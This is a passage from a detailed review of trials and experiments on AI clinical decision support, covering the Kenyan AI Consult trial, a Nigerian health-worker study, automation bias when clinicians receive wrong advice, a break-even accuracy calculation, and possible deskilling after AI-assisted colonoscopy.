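The control group had a failure rate of 2.0%, so an odds ratio of 0.77 means about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval runs from about nine fewer to nearly two more. A second model by the same team gives a range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool is unlikely to have halved the number of failures, but it may have prevented a few per 1,000 patients, made no difference, or caused one or two.

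The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because it was planned around too large an effect. Its target of about 9,000 patients was enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for any change in primary care. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate was 2%, as their plan had assumed.

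The earlier study of AI Consult gives a rough idea of what effect to expect. Korom and colleagues reported 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, and the physicians on their panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. But only 2% of patients in the later trial's control group had a treatment failure within two weeks. Even if treatment errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. Avoiding 7.2 errors per 100 visits would then prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect a difference that small.

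This calculation assumes that the errors AI Consult prevents are as dangerous as the average error. The benefit could be larger if it mostly prevents the most dangerous errors, or smaller if it mostly gets clinicians to fill gaps in their notes. Either way, recorded errors could fall substantially while the change in patients' health is too small for this trial to detect.

Trial co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. Better reasoning by the clinician may therefore make little difference to their health. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. A clinician who catches high blood pressure might prevent a stroke ten years later.

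Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than a repeat visit, but they are rarer still. In the main comparison, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The independent reviewers did not attribute any of the trial's serious events to the tool. The researchers call the assistance "safe" in the paper's summary, but the confidence interval for death or admission is too wide to support that, running from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. They caution in the discussion that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

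### Reasons the effect may have looked small

Penda added no incentives for using the tool during this trial. In the earlier study, much of the benefit appeared only after managers began coaching clinicians. The trial is a fair test of giving clinicians the software without further encouragement, but it doesn't show what the software could achieve with a sustained effort to get clinicians to use it.

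Some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from AI Consult. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the button version since February 2024, and the trial of the automatic version began four days after the earlier study ended. If clinicians in the control group kept the habits they had learned, both groups benefited and the difference between them shrank. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less room for improvement than in a typical clinic.

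The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which could have shifted the result in either direction. These patients were only about 1% of the total, but they matter more here than in most trials because each group had only about 100 failures. If many of them had gone to another clinic because they were still ill, the AI group's true result would be worse than reported, but if they had recovered and stopped answering the phone, their absence would make no difference.

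The trial was more independent of the tool's makers than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. However, two authors hold stock options in Penda, and Mateen works for PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, and hopes to introduce the tool in other countries through his work there.

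### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note. If half of the notes written without AI Consult had an acceptable treatment plan, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63% of the notes written with it did. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

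The software also let clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into the record. A copied sentence may reflect a real change of plan or only make the note read better. Copied text could also have helped the panel guess which notes came from the AI group, although the panel wasn't told.

Prescribing records are harder to improve without changing the care itself, and they changed much less. Among patients with a fever of 38 °C or more, 76% got antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. The panel judged the decision to give or withhold antibiotics correct for 42% with AI Consult and 46% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The groups also did not clearly differ in incorrect malaria treatment, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or care for malnourished children.

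These comparisons included only 315 patients with a fever and 59 who got malaria drugs, so a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the tool checked every one of these visits and had no visible effect on antibiotic prescribing for fever, one of the best-known forms of overtreatment in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be too ingrained for a prompt to change.

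Clinicians using the tool spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics after adjustment, while the model's fee was 4 cents. The University of Birmingham attributes the saving to more cost-conscious prescribing. That may be right, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the 4-cent fee excludes engineering and clinicians' time.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

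Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the usual complaint about drug warnings, which is that clinicians override most alerts and reviewers often agree with the overrides. Here most of the alerts were sound, but most of the clinicians' responses to them were unjustified. Most clinicians also acted on at least some of the advice. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have followed the advice only in part, even if the panel rejected every response in which the clinician followed it fully or ignored it. Clinicians apparently often made one of the suggested changes but left out others that the panel thought necessary.

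But an alert can be "safe and appropriate" without being important. An alert about a missing respiratory rate is appropriate, but ignoring it may do no harm to a child who is plainly breathing well. So the 91.8% does not show how many alerts pointed to a real problem. Consistent with this, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong.

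The panel also couldn't always know why a clinician had held back. A patient may have refused a test because of the price, or the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug. If the clinician didn't write that down, a reasonable decision would look unjustified. Such reasons probably don't explain most of the 716 cases, but they make 71.6% an upper estimate of poor decisions.

### Harmful advice in the button version

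The safety study of AI Consult's first version raised a more worrying possibility, that clinicians adopt bad advice more readily than good advice. Across the study's 1,469 consultations, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of 115 pieces of harmful advice (58%), but only 22% of beneficial advice.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The 22% appears to be the share of risky plans that became safer after the advice (118 of 547). Much of the harmful advice required no change to the plan. The researchers reviewed the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had written down. A clinician adopts that kind of advice by doing nothing, while adopting helpful advice usually requires a new test, a different drug or another conversation with the patient.

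So the gap has less to do with clinicians' judgement than it seems to, and more to do with how rarely they changed anything. It does point to a weakness in the tool, because when the model marks a clinician's mistake as acceptable, the clinician has one less reason to look again.

The model invented or misread information less often, in 3.4% of its answers. In one, it read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers found no patient whose health had suffered from the harmful advice. They disagreed about what was harmful, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

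### Physicians who had examined the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared note review with direct examination. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and included 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care. In understaffed public clinics, these workers may be the only provider a patient sees.

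Each of the 660 patients went through the same steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan, with a diagnosis, tests and drugs.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient afresh and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later rated the worker's original and revised plans, labelled only A and B.

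The workers' plans never affected anyone's care, so the researchers could compare two plans for the same patient without risk. Because of a software fault, physicians always saw the original plan first during the opening weeks, so the ratings come from 450 later patients.

Workers took the advice seriously. They changed the tests for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%, and they said the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. Three academic physicians in Kano, who had not met the patients, reviewed the plans for 59 of them and also preferred the revised versions. The physicians who had examined the patients mostly saw no difference:

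| Who rated the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Revised plans with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from records | 59 | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | 450 | 64% | 63% |

Only the improvement found by the academic physicians is statistically significant. The on-site physicians found small gains across all patients. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that left out care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. Missing and incorrect diagnoses did not change, and useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was also weak evidence that fewer plans had the most severe expected harm. If that reduction is real, the benefit may be concentrated in a few dangerous cases, which would barely change the average.

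### What a note leaves out

A reviewer who reads a note can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the drug fits the diagnosis. But if a health worker doesn't test a feverish child's neck for stiffness, a sign of meningitis, the note will describe an ordinary fever, and treatment for an ordinary fever will look correct. A physician who examines the child may find the stiff neck and see that the plan is dangerous.

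A language model that works from the note lacks any information the note omits, and so does the reviewer. The model can make the plan fit the recorded facts better, and a reviewer will rate the plan higher for that even if the facts are incomplete. This is a reason to discount the error reductions in the 2025 Kenyan study, but not to dismiss them, because a plan that contradicts the note is often wrong.

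Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in Kano to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model recommended more treatment for these patients, and the academic physicians thought this would do a lot of good. The academic physicians also had the on-site physician's notes and the test results, so missing facts cannot fully explain the disagreement. The on-site physicians may have doubted that a patient who came in for something else would keep taking the pills. Or they may have underestimated a long-term danger that the academics, who had four more years of training, understood better.

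If the second explanation is right, the note reviewers gave the better verdict. The 59 patients were also far from typical. The researchers picked them because the on-site physician had expected serious harm from the original plan or had rated the two plans very differently. When the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, judge the likely harm for the larger group from the records, it found only a small, non-significant improvement, so reviews based on records don't always favor the AI-assisted plan.

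### The laboratory's verdict

Abaluck and colleagues also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, to find out who had these conditions. The workers had planned malaria tests for more than half of the patients, though it was the dry season and only 2.6% had malaria. After receiving the model's advice, the workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised the worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

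The advice led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 for urinary infection, which also found one. These tests are cheap, so a few extra cases might justify them, but the model was not good at identifying which patients to test. Treatment for the three conditions was no more accurate after the advice.

The on-site physicians, much like the health workers, failed to order a blood test for about nine in ten of the patients whom laboratory results showed to be anaemic. So although direct examination is in some respects a better yardstick than a note, it can still miss a patient's illness.

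### Sorting good advice from bad

The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the "human in the loop" offered little protection against unhelpful advice.

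The detailed figures in their paper suggest a less bleak conclusion for some kinds of advice:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

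Workers were fairly good at telling good suggestions from bad ones when the suggestions concerned drugs or what to tell the patient, but they had almost no ability to do so for tests. The overall figure looks poor partly because many of the good suggestions concerned the history or examination, and workers seldom followed suggestions of that kind, good or bad. Combining categories in this way also reversed the Kenyan result.

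The sorting and the labelling both have weaknesses. GPT-5 classified the suggestions by whether they were closer to the physician's plan and whether workers had followed them. Some suggestions that departed from that plan, such as a blood test for an anaemic patient, would have been correct.

Better notes would help only a little. When the researchers replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, the model's suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

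### Where a benefit would be easier to detect

Many studies of AI advice don't measure patients' health. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found that only five of 11 studies reported patient outcomes. One reason, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), is that researchers can easily link a better diagnosis to the software, but deaths are harder to link to it because many other things affect whether a patient dies.

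A trial is more likely to show a benefit when the patients are sicker and the alert concerns a specific danger. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a system that reads heart tracings and warns the doctor when a hospital patient is at high risk of dying. The system isn't a language model and doesn't review the doctor's whole plan. The trial had 15,965 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or one fewer death for about every 140 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the system had classed as high-risk, for whom a warning could have made a difference.

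The Kenyan trial had fewer patients, and only six of them died, so it would not have detected an effect on deaths even if the tool had prevented half of them.

A planned intensive care trial, described in Veeva's *Point of care AI assistance and critical care outcomes*, will test a language model on much sicker patients. ChatGPT-5 will use each patient's records on admission to suggest diagnoses and treatments, but only the doctors of a randomly chosen group of patients will see its suggestions. The trial-listing site Syfrah lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with a target of 1,000 patients. The main outcome is again medical errors, which reviewers will look for in the charts, and deaths within 90 days are a secondary outcome. If a quarter of the patients would die without the tool, the trial would need about 2,200 patients to detect a fall to 20%, so it will probably also leave the effect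 on deaths uncertain.

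## What happens when the system is wrong?

In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, the language model made mistakes unpredictably, and reviewers often disagreed about which advice was mistaken. Other researchers plant wrong advice so they know when the system is wrong and can record how clinicians respond. Clinicians at every level of experience follow some of this wrong advice. They also ignore a lot of correct advice, which can do as much harm. A system that is sometimes wrong can therefore still help on average, and a short calculation shows how accurate it must be.

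### Wrong ratings for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS ratings to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

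| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for an unnecessary biopsy.

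The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the same mammograms without suggestions. The 12 might have been harder to begin with. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for ear infections in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 images of children's eardrums, first without suggestions and then with suggestions from an invented AI system that was right about 18 of them. With the suggestions, participants were correct 83% of the time when the system was right and 25% when it was wrong, a gap of 58 percentage points. But without suggestions, they had already done worse on the three images the system later got wrong (41%, against 67% for the others). Right suggestions raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong ones lowered it by 16, so the other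 26 points of the gap came from the difficulty of the images.

The same cause probably explains some of the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Guessing among five categories would give about 20% correct, and even a novice should do better than that unaided.

Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but how much depends on the measure. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. When the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 unaided. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. In the Swedish study, by contrast, wrong advice reduced correct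 answers from 56% to 36% among the most experienced doctors and from 35% to 17% among medical students. The drops were similar in percentage points (20 and 18), but the doctors lost about a third of their correct answers while the students lost about half.

### Missing prompts and real patients

A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, a drop of that size suggests that readers who expect the software to point out cancers may search less thoroughly where it marks nothing. More assertive software might strengthen that expectation,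 though this study didn't test that.

These experiments used archived images, so the mistakes harmed nobody, but some older evidence comes from ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The paper also cites a study in which erroneous prescribing alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

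### Physicians trained to question AI

An obvious response is to teach doctors that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

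| | Clean advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with error-free advice, the errors lowered the reasoning score on the other three by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice would be larger, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

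Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped; an untrained group might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so the physicians who got flawed advice may still have done better than they would have with no advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make trained physicians more careful.

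### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

Clinicians may doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both trust and acceptance among 68 members of a paid survey panel, 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each received 21 short cases with a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases.

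Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Those rejections include 26 cases in which a participant didn't answer within a time limit, and without them the rate is 13%. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This doesn't prove that they accepted advice they believed was wrong, because the average would also fall if some participants spotted the errors and rejected them while others noticed nothing.

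After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. This feedback had no obvious effect. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Participants accepted about half of the later wrong recommendations, though some of those may have been harder to spot. The survey company did not verify anyone's profession, and nurses don't usually make this kind of diagnosis, so the 50% acceptance rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic.

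Following wrong advice can also make the advice seem correct. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's result immediately.

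The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, and the difference would arise only because fewer of the second group got the drug. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the labels were correct. To discover the mistake, they had to compare only the treated patients in each group. Most apparently didn't, since on average they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that too.

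### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Dermatologists in Germany behaved very differently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 of them classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. After each answer, they saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Dermatologist switched to the AI's answer |
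|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Only the dermatologist | 569 | 82 (14%) |

When the AI disagreed with them, the dermatologists kept most of their correct answers, but they kept an even larger share of their wrong ones. Küper and colleagues report slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on incorrect advice across the whole study, but there is no sign that the dermatologists could tell the two apart in these disagreements. Their accuracy still rose by one percentage point because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements. It would have risen by about 15 points if they had always adopted the AI's answer.

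Other studies have found the same reluctance. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of disease in the lower gullet and disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it. Even in the mammography experiment, about one in five ratings was wrong when the correct answer was on the screen. Hedman and colleagues recorded 1,530 cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the invented AI was right. Participants still gave a wrong answer in 746 of them.

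Clinicians can lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed its correct suggestions or asked it the wrong questions, but according to the review, the trial did not measure which.

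*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the study of middle ear images from the section on tone, reports that clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer but abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct answer. People evidently change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice, so some of the errors and corrections attributed to the AI in experiments like these have other causes.

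### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers count. Choudhury and colleagues counted every wrong recommendation that a participant accepted, even if the participant would have reached the same answer anyway. Küper and colleagues counted only changes of mind. The Swedish data allow both counts. After wrong advice, participants gave a wrong answer in 585 of 777 cases (75%), but they had switched from a correct answer in only 174 (22%). The AI therefore looks more than three times as misleading under the first count as under the second.

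The dermatologists also gave their answers before they saw the advice, and people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made. The mammography readers apparently gave a single rating with the suggestion already on the screen. The Swedish participants answered first too, but they went through all 21 images before seeing them again in a new order with advice. Many had probably forgotten their first answers, which would make those answers easier to change.

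The tasks differ as well. A radiologist hesitating between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories can follow a wrong suggestion by moving one category, while a dermatologist has to change a diagnosis from benign to malignant or the reverse. Specialists who see skin lesions every day also have more reason to trust their own judgement than nurses asked to diagnose from a short description. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found two in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. But five of the ten studies that measured how expertise affects clinicians' use of advice found no clear relationship.

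Whether the advice comes from a machine may matter less. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. No study has varied all of these features separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### How accurate the advice has to be

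Suppose right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by *G* percentage points over what they achieve alone, and wrong advice lowers it by *L* points. If the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in accuracy is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Advice therefore helps on average when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The threshold can be below 50% because clinicians reject some wrong advice, and because wrong advice adds no error when the clinician would have been wrong anyway.

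Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured both quantities among 94 radiographers and radiography students, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI system was poor, with the right answer for only 12 of 21 examinations. Across all readers, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when it was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the break-even accuracy is 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8), or 26%. The same calculation for other groups, including those in the Swedish study, gives a wide range:

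| Group | Gain from right advice (*G*) | Loss from wrong advice (*L*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography, all readers | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
| Radiography, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Radiography, qualified | 14.7 | 4.3 | 23% |
| Eardrum images, all participants | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Eardrum images, medical students | 14 | 18 | 56% |
| Eardrum images, 11 or more years' experience | 16 | 20 | 56% |

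The radiography students needed more accurate advice than qualified radiographers because wrong advice harmed their performance twice as much. They also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's advice, in 33% of cases compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers. The eardrum figures show no such advantage for experience, but they are based on only three images with wrong advice.

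The radiography thresholds are probably too low. Participants first judged single images, then gave a final answer about the whole examination after looking at its images again. That second look may have improved their answers without any help from the AI. If it added four points, the true gain from right advice would be 9.4 points and the true loss from wrong advice 8.8, which raises the break-even accuracy for all readers from 26% to 48%. Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. Students and qualified radiographers together gave 48 correct final answers after wrong advice, but the total for all readers is 52. In addition, 40 of the 94 participants looked at the X-rays on a phone.

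The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial can't supply a break-even figure, because neither measured what clinicians would have done without advice.

The formula also assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same when the system's accuracy changes, which is probably false. Average trust among the radiography participants fell from about 4 to 3.3 out of 5 as they used the unreliable AI. People who distrust a system lose less from its mistakes but also gain less from its correct answers. If a system is nearly always right, users may instead become so used to agreeing with it that they accept its rare errors too.

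The biggest assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by wrong advice is five times as harmful as one that right advice prevents, *L* is multiplied by five, and the threshold for all radiography readers rises from 26% to 64%. This concern is realistic because the AI made the students better at recognising normal X-rays (up 10.1 points) but worse at finding abnormalities (down 3.4). With the study's mix of 12 normal and nine abnormal examinations, the advice did more harm than good if missing an abnormality is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, as many doctors would say it is for a broken wrist in a child.

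### What assertiveness changes

Now suppose a more assertive design makes clinicians follow the same advice more often, and raises their uptake of right and wrong advice in the same proportion. If uptake rises by half, both *G* and *L* become half as large again. The average effect grows by half too, but it doesn't change from harm to benefit or the reverse. The radiography students' figures illustrate this:

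| Share of advice that is right | Change in accuracy with the original design | Change with uptake 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −1.7 points | −2.5 points |
| 42% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 57% | +3.3 points | +4.9 points |
| 80% | +8.5 points | +12.7 points |

Assertiveness is therefore worth adding to a system that already helps, but it makes a harmful system worse. Under the earlier rule, firm wording is worthwhile when the system is right in more than half of its disagreements with the clinician. That rule also weighs benefit against harm, but it counts only the disagreements.

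Acceptance of correct and wrong recommendations can't always rise in equal proportion, though. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants already accepted 84% of correct recommendations but only 50% of wrong ones. Forcing them to accept every recommendation would raise the first figure by 16 percentage points and the second by 50. This would help only if more than about 75% of the recommendations were correct, and in that study 48% were. The dermatologists, by contrast, ignored so much correct advice that a more assertive system as accurate as theirs could have helped them considerably.

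Pressing clinicians to follow advice can do the most harm when they can already tell good advice from bad, because it can override their judgement. For those who can't, like the Nigerian health workers who followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate, the result depends mostly on how accurate the advice is.

Direct evidence on forceful advice is limited. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more when its advice was phrased as an instruction than when it was phrased as neutral information. In another, diagnosis improved overall when clinicians were shown the AI's level of certainty, but they did worse when that level was high. Assertiveness lowers the break-even accuracy only if it increases uptake of right advice proportionally more than uptake of wrong advice. Reserving firm wording for near-certain cases, as suggested earlier,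 could achieve this, but a system's own confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. In one of the radiography examinations, the AI missed an abnormality and reported 99.3% confidence in its answer.

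## Do clinicians lose skill when they work with these systems?

Clinicians who work with a system for months might become worse at the job when it is off, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported the first sign of this in ordinary care. After four Polish centres introduced AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients when they worked without it. Later studies have not found such a decline, and lower effort or a change in patients could explain the Polish result just as well as lost skill.

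### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

*AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "deskilling" in the strict sense of losing an acquired skill through lack of practice. To demonstrate this loss, researchers would have to test experienced clinicians without AI, give AI to a randomly chosen half for some months, and then test everyone again without it.

Trainees who work with AI may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for ultrasound staff, warns that people who learn only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. Testing trainees before and after a period with AI would reveal little about AI's effect on their learning, because they improve with practice anyway. Researchers would have to compare them with trainees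 taught without AI, and test both groups unaided.

Clinicians may also keep their skill but make less effort. AI prompts seem to encourage less careful searching, which could become a habit that persists on days when the software is off. A doctor with that habit should recover soon after the software is permanently removed, but one who has lost skill would do badly even when trying hard. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a simple before-and-after comparison can't distinguish reduced effort from lost skill.

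### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The AI system analyzes the video and marks suspected growths on the screen without the doctor requesting it.

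The four centres introduced this software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It was then active only on some dates, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

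| | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | After AI arrived, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for differences between patients.

In the last column, even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. Such software raised detection by an average of 8.1 points in 20 randomised trials, so detection should have risen if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors had become worse at the procedure even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

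### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed time to see patients from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Critics have suggested that this increase may have led doctors to hurry, but their total workload may not have risen, since the screening appointments had stopped. Knowing how long they spent inspecting each bowel would have helped settle the question, but nobody recorded it.

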